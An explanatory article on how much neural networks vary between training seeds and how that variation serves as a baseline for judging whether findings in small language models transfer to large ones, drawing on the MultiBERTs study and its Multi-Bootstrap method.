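# Variation between random training seeds as a baseline for judging whether small models represent large ones

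## What is a training seed, and what is a small model meant to tell us about a large one?

A training seed is the number from which a computer generates the random choices in a neural network's training run, mainly the starting values of the weights and the order of the training data. Two runs with the same program, data and settings but different training seeds produce different models. The size of that difference matters to researchers who study small language models in place of large ones. They hope that a finding from a small, cheap model also holds in a model hundreds or thousands of times its size, but a finding that disappears when they retrain the small model with a different seed is weak evidence about the large one. The usual measure of the difference is the seed spread, which is the standard deviation of some quantity, such as test accuracy, across runs that differ only in their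 training seed.

### From seed to model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters. A small model has millions of these and a large one many billions. Training starts with random weights. Each step measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts a batch of text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This repeats for thousands of steps. Pretraining is the long first phase, on general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later phase on a particular task, such as answering medical questions. Each phase involves its own random choices, so a fine-tuned model has both a pretraining seed and a fine-tuning seed. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. For example, a run of 5,000 steps might save checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 4,000.

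The seed controls different things in different software. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed affected the starting weights but not the data shuffling, so all three runs in each comparison saw the same examples in the same order. The published standard deviations therefore cover only one of the two main sources of variation.

Hardware adds variation that no seed controls. A computer rounds after every addition, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two it adds first. With four digits of precision, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and their order can change from run to run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names two causes: software that chooses among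 algorithms automatically, and "atomic" operations, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Two types of GPU may also add in different orders when they run the same code, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains.

### Starting weights against data order

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured the two main sources separately in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained language models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, using hardware set up to repeat its arithmetic exactly, so that only the starting weights and the data order could differ. The standard deviation of the loss was about 0.0082 across five runs in which both varied, 0.0076 across five in which only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 across five in which only the data order varied.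 For comparison, increasing the number of parameters tenfold under a standard recipe lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

If the two sources affected the loss independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105, which does not match the measured value. Five runs are too few to rule out independence, because even if the losses follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval from five runs stretches from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated standard deviation. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) provides firmer evidence from a small image classifier trained 100 times under each condition. The table compares the two experiments.

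| What differs between runs | Standard deviation of loss, language model | Standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points, image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 | 0.23 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 | 0.25 |
| Random cropping and flipping of images only | – | 0.23 |
| GPU arithmetic only | – | 0.22 |
| One bit of one starting weight | – | 0.21 |
| All sources together | 0.0082 | 0.26 |
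| Expected if the separate sources added up | 0.0105 | 0.47 |

The one-bit row explains the other rows. Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, kept everything else the same, and got nearly the full spread. They found the same in a small language model. A slightly different weight produces a slightly different correction at the next step, and the difference grows until the two runs are about as far apart as two unrelated ones. Adding a second source of randomness therefore barely increases the spread. The effect depends on the network having hidden layers, the layers between input and output. In a linear model, which has none, the same one-bit change altered no predictions on the test data.

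How early the disturbance must come is less settled. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied networks partway through training, altered one copy once, and trained both on identical data. Changing a single weight near the start made the copies diverge, but the sensitivity fell quickly afterwards. Summers and Dinneen held everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and still found almost as much variation at the end. The two results are compatible because a new shuffling order introduces differences at every later step, while Kwok and colleagues made only one change.

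Language models are also more sensitive to small changes at some points in training than at others. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) perturbed the weights of a 77-million-parameter model by about 10⁻⁵ and continued training for 1,000 steps on the same data. After a perturbation at step 2,000, the perturbed and unperturbed copies differed in their most likely next token in roughly 27% of cases. After one at step 4,000, they differed in only 1 to 1.5%. The average loss hardly differed in either case, so two runs can have nearly the same loss and still make different predictions.

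Researchers have long disagreed about whether starting weights or data order matters more. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, lists two earlier studies that favour starting weights and one that favours data order. He also repeats the one-bit result, but adds that it depends on how long training lasts. Part of the disagreement may come from the training settings. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the starting weights in image classifiers, rather than drawing new weights of the same size. Under a simple training method with small steps, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across the sizes they tried. It varied by 4.3 points under Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step for each weight, and did not vary under a well-tuned version of the simple method.

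For language models, the evidence suggests that starting weights and data order contribute about equally to the variation between seeds. PolyPythias, a public collection of small language models trained from several seeds, includes versions that vary only one or the other. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found slightly larger deviations among those that varied only the data order. Starting weights also matter in larger models. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially when only the starting weights changed.

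The comparison also depends on whether the test data are in-distribution, meaning of the same kind as the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning systematically different from them. For example, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained small models on geometric facts about cities, then fine-tuned them to work out the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. New examples of that sort are in-distribution, and examples that mix the two groups are OOD. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), starting weights and data order affected OOD accuracy to about the same degree, but neither affected in-distribution accuracy.

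Yang and Park tested whether some starting weights are better than others regardless of data order by combining the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others. How well a run had done on OOD examples did not predict how its starting weights would do with another order, or how its order would do with other starting weights. Performance on these examples depended on the combination, so for most purposes it makes sense to vary both at once and treat the training seed as a single source of variation.

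### Small models as testbeds

A testbed is a small model, or a set of them, that researchers study in place of a large one, mainly because large models are expensive to train. A leading model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that its developers must make decisions at a scale where they can train only once. Scale here means the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used in training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million parameters in under an hour each on a single GPU. When runs are this short, a researcher can change one ingredient at a time and repeat every run.

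A testbed is faithful if its results on a stated question also hold for the large models it represents. According to *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), improvements in the small model should reliably predict improvements in the large one. Faithfulness depends on the question, so a testbed that ranks training datasets correctly may not predict which tasks a large model can do.

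Training more small models cannot by itself show that they represent a large one faithfully. König and colleagues distinguish statistical validity (whether an estimate is reliable given limited data) from external validity (whether it applies to the setting of interest). Training enough small models secures statistical validity, but external validity requires at least some experiments at a larger scale. Predictions from small models have had mixed success so far. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, and several others in which predictions failed once the mix of training data changed.

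Some failures of small models to represent large ones have little to do with size. Researchers must choose training settings called hyperparameters, such as how far to move the weights at each step. Lourie and colleagues found that small models were much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only four settings per model size, they could see no regular relation between size and loss, but with 256 they recovered an accurate one. Their largest model had 268 million parameters, so the result does not cover models of the size now in use, but it means that a badly tuned small model can seem unrepresentative because of its tuning rather than its size.

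Anyone making a claim about transfer also has to specify whether it concerns an artifact or a procedure. An artifact is one particular trained model, and a procedure is the recipe of architecture, data and settings that could produce many. For example, the copy of the language model BERT that Google released is an artifact, and the recipe used to train it is a procedure. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) drew this distinction and supplied 25 retrained copies of BERT so that researchers could study the procedure. Claims about transfer across scale nearly always concern procedures, because nobody expects the quirks of one particular small model to appear in a large one. Researchers cannot tell from a single run which of the model's properties are quirks.

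### Four kinds of claim

The most familiar claim is about an average score, such as a recipe's mean loss or its mean accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Larger models usually score better, so a small model's score is not a direct estimate of a large model's, but a formula might predict the large model's score from the scores of several smaller ones. Variation between seeds gives each of those smaller models' scores an error bar.

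Often a researcher needs to know only the direction of an effect, such as whether dataset A gives a better model than dataset B. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measure how well small models predict this. They train models on 25 different datasets, compare every pair of datasets at a small model size and again at a larger one, and call the share of pairs in which the same dataset wins both times "decision accuracy". Predicting the direction is a weaker claim than predicting the score, because a small model can get the direction right and the size of the effect wrong. Even the direction is unreliable when two datasets give similar scores, because a change of seed can reverse their order.

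Other claims concern how often an outcome occurs. Yang and Park trained 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed. On the OOD examples, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 15 models (5.4%) reached 0.30 or more. A mean and standard deviation describe such results poorly. They are even less informative when results are bimodal, meaning that they fall into two clusters with few in between. If half the runs solve a task and half fail it completely, the average matches no run at all. A single outlier run, whose results lie far from those of other seeds with the same settings, can also distort both statistics. Claims about frequency are also the hardest to check at a large scale, because a developer who trains a large model once sees only one success or failure, which is compatible with almost any underlying rate.

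The last kind of claim is about an internal mechanism. Most language models are transformers, which are networks built from many layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are components that move information from some positions in the text to others. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One common kind of head draws on the token immediately before the current one. In an induction circuit, such a head works with a second head to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again.

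Whether a mechanism transfers depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways in which two models can match. Both may contain a head with a given function, have it at a similar depth, develop it at a similar point in training, or connect it to other components in a similar way. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so if head 1 of layer 3 has a certain function in one model, there is no reason to expect the same of head 1 of layer 3 even in a model that differs only in its seed. But the claim that some head develops that function after about two billion tokens of training could hold for every seed and every model size.

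## Why compare differences between model sizes with differences between seeds?

Retraining a small model with a new seed is far cheaper than training a large one, and there is a simple argument that a result should survive this test before anyone expects it to survive a change of size:

1. Two models that differ only in their training seed are more alike than two models of different sizes.
2. A result that disappears under a small change gives no reason to expect that it would survive a larger one.
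3. So if a result disappears when researchers retrain the small model with a new seed, it gives no reason to expect the same result in a large model.

If "more alike" refers to what the researcher changes, then models that differ only in seed are more alike than models that differ in size, almost by definition. A larger model has more weights, so it cannot start from the same values as the smaller one, and changing the size also changes the starting weights. Whether models of different sizes also behave more differently after training is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the quantity measured.

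Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, trained BERT in five sizes, with ten pretraining seeds per size and five fine-tuning runs from each. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-Large, with 24 layers, scored 2.5 percentage points higher than BERT-Base, with 12, whereas two Base models with different fine-tuning seeds differed by only 0.1 points. One of the two sizes was right and the other wrong on 11.5% of questions, but two Base models gave different answers on 8.5% of questions if they shared a pretraining seed and on 10.6% if they did not. Size therefore mattered much more than the seed for average accuracy but hardly more for individual answers, so a claim about either quantity has to be compared with seed variation in that same quantity.

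Zhong and colleagues also used seeds to find questions on which larger models really are worse. They compared BERT-Large with the four-layer BERT-Mini and counted the questions on which Large did worse on average across seeds. Some of these would appear by chance, so they also compared two mixed groups, each with five pretrained models of each size. Differences between the mixed groups could come only from the seeds. After subtracting the count from this baseline comparison, they concluded that Large was worse on at least 4% of the questions, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher.

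### "Minimally different" models

Trott (2025) makes a version of this argument about mechanisms inside language models. Trott argues that researchers who hope to generalize at all should first find some agreement between "minimally different" models, such as two with the same architecture and training data but different seeds.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher studying Pythia, a family of public language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researcher finds two attention heads in layer 4 of the smallest model that track which adjectives belong to which noun. Head numbers are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this in a copy retrained from a different seed or in the 70-million-parameter model. But a broader claim, such as that some head in the middle layers does this, might hold in both. A failed seed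 test can therefore be a reason to restate a claim more generally rather than drop it.

When researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, they typically do not know whether it exists in another seed or in the larger GPT-2 Medium, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, checked its findings across both seeds and sizes. It repeated its experiments on the available seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and its analysis of attention heads on the 410-million-parameter one.

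One objection Trott considers is that interpretability research explains single cases, so it need not generalize. Trott accepts that generalization would then not matter, but replies that the field does seem to be looking for universal circuits. If there were none, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one and hope that those models stopped changing. The objection has some force for an engineer who is auditing one deployed model and has no interest in others, but it doesn't help anyone who studies a small model in place of a large one, because they are already generalizing.

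A related objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in any new model, making it unnecessary to generalize from old ones. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of which models are similar and in what respects, if only to make sense of all the results. The tools would also need access to the large model, which people who work with testbeds often lack.

The most practical objection is that developers of most models release only one seed. Trott replies that this makes generalization hard to study but no less important, and points to Pythia and OLMo 2, another openly documented family, as places to start. The reply is sound, but many published claims about mechanisms will remain untested.

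Trott also defends using a very simple test case, heads that attend to the previous token. If researchers cannot establish generalization between seeds for these heads, they are unlikely to establish it for complex circuits. The heads appeared at similar points in training across seeds, but less consistently in the same layer.

### What one run at each size can show

The argument becomes more exact if we divide any measured result into three parts:

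result = average at that scale + seed deviation + measurement error

The average at a given scale is the mean over all the models that the same recipe could produce at that scale. The seed deviation is the real difference between a particular model and that average. Measurement error is the difference between a model's true value and its measured value, which can arise because the test has a limited number of questions. Claims about transfer usually concern the averages. König and colleagues likewise define the effect of changing a training recipe as the difference between the expected outcomes with and without the change.

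Suppose a researcher claims that the average score on some test is the same at two scales. One small model scores 60 and one large model scores 64. The seed spread is 3 points at both scales, and for simplicity there is no measurement error. The gap between the two scores contains two independent seed deviations, so their variances add:

standard deviation of the gap = √(3² + 3²) = 3√2 ≈ 4.2 points

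The observed gap of 4 points is slightly less than one standard deviation. If the deviations follow a bell curve and the two averages are identical, about 35% of such pairs will show a gap at least this large in either direction. But if the large model's average is really 8 points higher, about 17% of pairs will still show an advantage of 4 points or less. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −4.3 to 12.3 points. The data therefore do not establish whether transfer occurs.

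Comparing effects across scales is even harder, because each effect is already a difference between two runs. Suppose dataset A beats dataset B by 6 points in the small model and by 2 points in the large one. The advantage seems to have shrunk by 4 points, but this figure comes from four runs. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the standard deviation of the figure is 3√4 = 6 points.

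Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) already apply a rule of this kind in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 123 models to compare 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. They count a gap between two runs' overall scores only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation expected between runs that differ only in their seed. In the invented example, the gap would have to reach about 8.5 points. For single languages, they require only that the gap exceed one seed spread. If scores follow a bell curve, about 48% of pairs that differ only in their seed would pass this weaker rule.

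The error bars in many papers leave out seed deviation. A common method, the bootstrap, draws new sets of test questions at random from the existing ones and records how much the score changes. Because the trained models stay the same, the method does not measure how much a difference between two models would change with retraining, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. Conversely, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that running new seeds on a fixed set of questions does not measure the error from the choice of questions. Researchers who want to generalize to new models and new questions need to estimate both sources of error.

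Researchers can seldom measure the seed spread for the large model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* handles a similar problem by pooling the spread from all training conditions that have several seeds and applying it to those with only one. This is reasonable when the conditions are alike, but less so across scales, because the spread may change with size. Heineman and colleagues also consider seed variation too expensive to measure in large models, and instead use the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. But those checkpoints share their starting weights and most of their training, so the variation between them may leave out differences that arise early.

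### What the argument does not prove

A result can be the same across seeds in small models and still not transfer to a large one, because agreement between seeds establishes statistical validity but not external validity. For example, König and colleagues note that the best learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, usually falls as models grow. A hundred small models trained with different seeds could therefore share a best learning rate that is too high for the large model.

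Abilities that appear only above a certain model size are an extreme case. Below that size every seed fails, so the spread between seeds is close to zero. A researcher who concluded that larger models would also fail would be wrong, and training more small models with different seeds would not reveal the mistake.

A small model can match a large one even when small models trained from different seeds disagree. For example, a task may be at the edge of what a small model can learn, so that half the runs learn it and half do not, while every large model learns it easily. A researcher who trained one small model and happened to get a successful run would correctly conclude that the large model can learn the task, even though the small-model result does not replicate reliably across seeds.

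Some evidence suggests that variation can shrink in this way. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that late in training the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. But this possibility is of limited practical use, because when some small runs succeed and others fail, only evidence from larger models can show which small runs are representative. The argument concerns what a researcher has reason to believe, and an unreplicated result can still turn out to be true.

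Claims about how often an outcome occurs are a different kind of exception, because they describe disagreement between seeds. Yang and Park found that about 5% of pretraining seeds did fairly well on out-of-distribution examples, and one more seed that did badly would not contradict this. The finding would fail to replicate if a second large set of seeds gave a very different percentage. For such claims, the argument still applies to the percentage, rather than to the outcome of any one run.

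### How much of the seed spread is test-set noise?

A measured seed spread includes measurement error as well as real differences between models. If most of it is error, scores can vary between seeds even though the models are about equally good. Jordan found this for ordinary image classifiers. He trained one 60,000 times with different seeds and split its test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The best quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 percentage points, so their high scores on the first half were due to luck with those images rather than to noticeably better models.

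Jordan also derived a correction that separates the two parts. Suppose that 30% of runs get a certain question wrong. For that question, each run is like the toss of a biased coin, with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If errors on different questions are independent, the variance of the whole test score is the sum of these variances divided by *n*², where *n* is the number of questions. Real differences in quality add to this variance, because a worse model tends to make more errors on many questions. The correction therefore subtracts the coin-toss variance from the measured variance and multiplies the remainder by *n*/(*n* − 1), which is almost 1 for a large test. This estimates the variance that would remain if the test had an unlimited number of similar questions.

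He applied it to BERT-Base and BERT-Large, fine-tuning each 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, with a test of 1,725 questions. In the table, the row for independent errors follows from the other two.

| Standard deviation across runs, in percentage points | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on the test set | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Due to independent errors | 0.77 | 0.83 |
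| Estimated true spread | 0.21 | 2.08 |

The test-set noise was about the same for both models, but it accounted for 93% of the variance in BERT-Base and only 14% in BERT-Large, whose fine-tuning was unstable. BERT-Large's measured spread was about 3 times that of BERT-Base, and its true spread, without the test-set noise, was about 10 times as large.

The correction shows how to make a gap between two runs more informative, but does not itself make the gap more informative. Suppose the spread of 3 points in the invented example were mostly test noise, with a true spread of only 1 point. The measured gap would still have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, but a much larger test would reduce that to about 1.4 points without any new training. If the spread were real, a larger test would not help, and the researcher would need more runs.

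In-distribution seed spread can also reflect real differences between the trained models. When Jordan trained the image classifier for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the measured spread was 0.56 points and the estimated true spread was 0.52. Language models often see most of their pretraining text only once, so the short runs may be the closer comparison, although Jordan did not study pretraining. He also found larger true spreads when the test images differed systematically from the training images.

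Whether differences between seeds persist across test sets also depends on the quantity measured and the dataset. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) applied a similar two-test check to certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small disturbance will change the classifier's answer. For models trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between robustness on the two test sets was at least 96.6%, so some seeds did produce more robust models. For models trained on the Mars Frost dataset, it was as low as 31.1%.

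### A study that measured its own noise floor

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training datasets and schedules before measuring the variation between seeds. To measure it, they retrained one configuration of a model with about 35 billion parameters, changing only the fine-tuning seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The researchers used this variation as their null, the difference to expect when an intervention has no effect. Every effect of data or training recipe they had measured was smaller than the range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

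The usual error bar would not have shown them this variation. With 1,000 test questions, they put the sampling error at ±3.4 points, and they describe the training variance as roughly twice as large. Test-set noise of the kind Jordan identified cannot explain much of the training variance. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, subtracting all the sampling variance would lower the standard deviation only from 4.4 to about 4.0.

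The size of this noise floor is very uncertain because it comes from three runs of one configuration. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs nearly agree, so the third may be an outlier. Its score is low partly because it failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

One accuracy effect did hold up. Leaving out the half of the training data that had no written reasoning raised the score by 6.9 points. This is also less than the range between seeds, but the estimate comes from 15 separately trained models rather than a single pair, so much of the variation between seeds averages out. Some other measures hardly varied between the three seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. These three runs were therefore enough to show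 a stable change in the language of the reasoning, but not to detect a difference of a few points in accuracy.

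## What did retraining BERT 25 times show?

In 2021 a team at Google Research retrained the language model BERT 25 times with different training seeds. The 25 models scored similarly on most standard tests but differed widely on a measure of gender bias. The team released the models as MultiBERTs, with a statistical method for drawing conclusions from several seeds.

During pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of each passage, from the text on both sides. Thousands of papers reported on BERT, according to *The MultiBERTs*, but most results relied on a few published checkpoints because pretraining was too expensive to repeat. This made it hard to tell whether a finding came from BERT's design or from chance in one training run. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a 2022 review by Bethard of 85 language-processing papers.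 More than half used random seeds in potentially risky ways, and 24 used a single fixed seed.

### Twenty-five runs of one recipe

The team trained each copy of BERT-Base, the 12-layer version, for two million steps on books and English Wikipedia. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, which are processors built for machine learning, so all 25 runs took about 43,200 chip-hours. For five of the runs, the team also saved 28 intermediate checkpoints each so that others could study how the models developed.

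The training recipe differed slightly from the one Google used for the original BERT. The exact original training text was no longer available, so the team used a newer collection that Turc and colleagues had assembled in 2019 by the same method. The team also doubled the number of training steps from one million to two million and used long passages throughout, whereas the original had trained mostly on short ones.

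The team compared the new models with the original by fine-tuning each model five times per task and averaging the results. The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On most tasks, the original BERT scored between the best and worst of the 25 new models. But it beat all of them at recognizing whether two questions posted online mean the same thing, and it did worse than the new models on SQuAD. On the second version of SQuAD, the 95% confidence interval for the new models' advantage was 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points.

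Seeds alone may not explain these exceptions. After one million steps, the new models matched the original on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE. After two million, they matched it on GLUE and scored well above it on SQuAD. The team found it hard to match the original on every task with a single group of settings, and described the original as an apparent outlier. Because there is only one copy of the original, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from its seed and how much from undocumented differences in the training recipe.

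As in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, models with similar average scores disagreed about some individual questions. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two models gave the same answer 93.6% of the time when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and 90.1% of the time when their pretraining seeds differed too. Models differed more on a set of sentence pairs written to defeat common shortcuts, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

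### Resampling seeds and questions together

The ordinary bootstrap redraws only the test questions. The team's method, the Multi-Bootstrap, redraws the seeds as well. Its target is θ, the average performance of all the models that the recipe could produce, on all questions of the kind in the test. The estimate of θ is the mean score of the available models:

θ̂ = (1/n_s) × [L̂(S₁) + L̂(S₂) + … + L̂(S_{n_s})]

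Here n_s is the number of seeds and L̂(S_j) is the test score of the model trained with seed S_j. The method then estimates how far θ̂ is likely to be from θ:

1. Draw n_s seeds at random from the available ones, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw test questions in the same way, as many as the test contains.
3. Score every drawn seed on the drawn questions, and take the mean.
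4. Repeat many times. The team used 1,000 repetitions.

The spread of these 1,000 means estimates the error in θ̂. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages their results before resampling, because five runs of one model provide evidence about only one pretraining seed.

Suppose there are three seeds and four questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

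| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Seed B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Seed C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The estimate is θ̂ = 0.50. One draw might contain seeds A, A and C with questions 1, 2, 2 and 4. Seed A then scores 0.75 both times and seed C scores 0.25, so the mean is 0.58. Another draw might contain seeds B, C and C with questions 1, 3, 3 and 4, for a mean of 0.25. There are 3³ × 4⁴ = 6,912 equally likely draws, and the standard deviation of their means is 0.23. Redrawing only the questions would give 0.19, and redrawing only the seeds would give 0.12, so both would understate the uncertainty in the estimate.

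The team proved that the method gives the right error distribution when there are many seeds and many questions. The proof also shows where the error comes from:

variance of θ̂ ≈ V_q/n_x + V_s/n_s

V_q is the variance between questions in how often models get them right, n_x is the number of questions, and V_s is the variance between seeds in true performance. Adding questions shrinks only the first term, and adding seeds shrinks only the second. In the example, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22, close to the exact figure.

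The theorem assumes that the seeds and the questions are independent random draws, and that performance is an average of scores on single questions. The squares of those scores must also have a finite average, as they always do when answers are marked right or wrong. The numbers of seeds and questions must grow without limit in a fixed proportion. Real studies are furthest from this last condition, since they may have thousands of questions but only five seeds, and the theorem does not show how many seeds are enough. With five, the bootstrap captures on average only four fifths of the variance between seeds, because it measures each model's deviation from the mean of the same five models.

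### Paired, unpaired and fixed comparisons

Most studies compare two sets of models, and the right way to resample depends on how the sets are related. In a paired design, researchers change existing models, for example by training each one for longer, so every seed has a "before" and an "after" version. The Multi-Bootstrap draws the same seeds and questions for both versions, so general differences in quality between seeds largely cancel out of the comparison.

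In an unpaired design, the two groups of models come from separate training runs. The method still uses the same questions for both groups but draws the seeds for each group independently. This treats the errors from the two sets of seeds as uncorrelated, which is cautious unless seeds that do well in one group tend to do badly in the other.

When there is only one score to compare with, such as human performance or the score of a model trained only once, the team recommends putting a confidence interval around the retrained models' average score and noting where the single score falls. This was the only way to compare the MultiBERTs with the original BERT. Someone with 25 small models and one large one is in the same position, and cannot learn from this comparison how much the large model's score would change with another seed.

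The example above shows how much pairing can help. Suppose further training lets each model answer one more question correctly, raising the scores from 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 to 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50. Each seed improves by 0.25, so redrawing the seeds in pairs always gives a difference of 0.25. If the same six scores came from unrelated models, redrawing the seeds would give differences with a standard deviation of 0.17.

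The team used pairing to test whether the second million training steps had improved BERT. On MNLI, average accuracy across five seeds rose from 0.837 to 0.844. The bootstrap distributions for the two training lengths overlapped heavily, but the paired difference was almost always positive. The p-value, here the share of bootstrap draws in which the difference has the opposite sign, was below 0.001. On RTE, a related task, the gain was larger (0.011), but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.141).

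The MNLI p-value probably overstates the evidence. If all five seeds improved, resampling the seeds alone could not produce a decline. But if the extra training had no effect and each seed were equally likely to improve or decline, all five would improve about 3% of the time.

### A stable accuracy and an unstable bias

The team's main case study was on coreference, or working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The technician told the customer that he had finished", a system should link "he" to the technician. Winogender, a set of 720 such sentences, covers 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. Each occupation gets a score for how differently a system treats male and female pronouns. The bias measure is the correlation between these scores and the occupations' gender balance in US employment statistics. The correlation is 0 if the system's errors do not follow the statistics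 and 1 if they follow them exactly.

For each of the 25 models, the team kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top five times. Accuracy hardly depended on the pretraining seed, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these models would have concluded that BERT was nearly free of this bias or strongly biased, depending on the seed.

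Some of this range could have come from the small classifiers rather than from BERT. To check, the team averaged the five scores for each pretraining seed, which gave 0.45 ± 0.11. They then ignored the seeds and averaged random sets of five scores, which gave 0.45 ± 0.05. If pretraining had not mattered, the two spreads would have been about equal. The team also trained 25 new classifiers on each of five BERT models. Four of these models looked more alike than before, but the fifth still differed, with a correlation of 0.571 compared with 0.368 for one of the four (p = 0.009).

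The team next tried to reduce the bias by training on text in which a program had randomly swapped gendered pronouns such as "he" and "she". They continued training each of the 25 models on this text for another 50,000 steps. They also trained 25 new models on such text from scratch for the full two million steps, 40 times as many.

| Comparison | What the bootstrap redraws | Change in bias correlation | p-value |
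|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training against the original 25 models (paired) | Seeds and occupations | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Full retraining against continued training (unpaired) | Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Full retraining against continued training (unpaired) | Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Full retraining against continued training (unpaired) | Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

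Continued training lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The ranges overlapped, at roughly 0.1 to 0.7 before and 0.0 to 0.4 after, but the bias fell for most seeds.

It is less clear whether full retraining reduced the bias further. Redrawing only the seeds makes the advantage look secure, but that result applies only to these 60 occupations. Redrawing only the occupations gives a p-value close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but only for these particular models. A claim about the training method in general requires redrawing both, and the evidence is then weak (p = 0.132). The difference of 0.064 may still be real.

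The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a correlation is not an average of scores on individual questions. The team conjectures that the method also works for other measures that behave like averages in large samples. A correlation usually does, although 60 occupations is a fairly small sample.

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), for example, averages each problem's result over three training seeds and then resamples only the problems.

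The Winogender result is a reason not to judge a testbed's stability by the headline score alone. A researcher who saw accuracy vary by only about a point between seeds might reasonably decide that one seed was enough, and then use that model to study bias.

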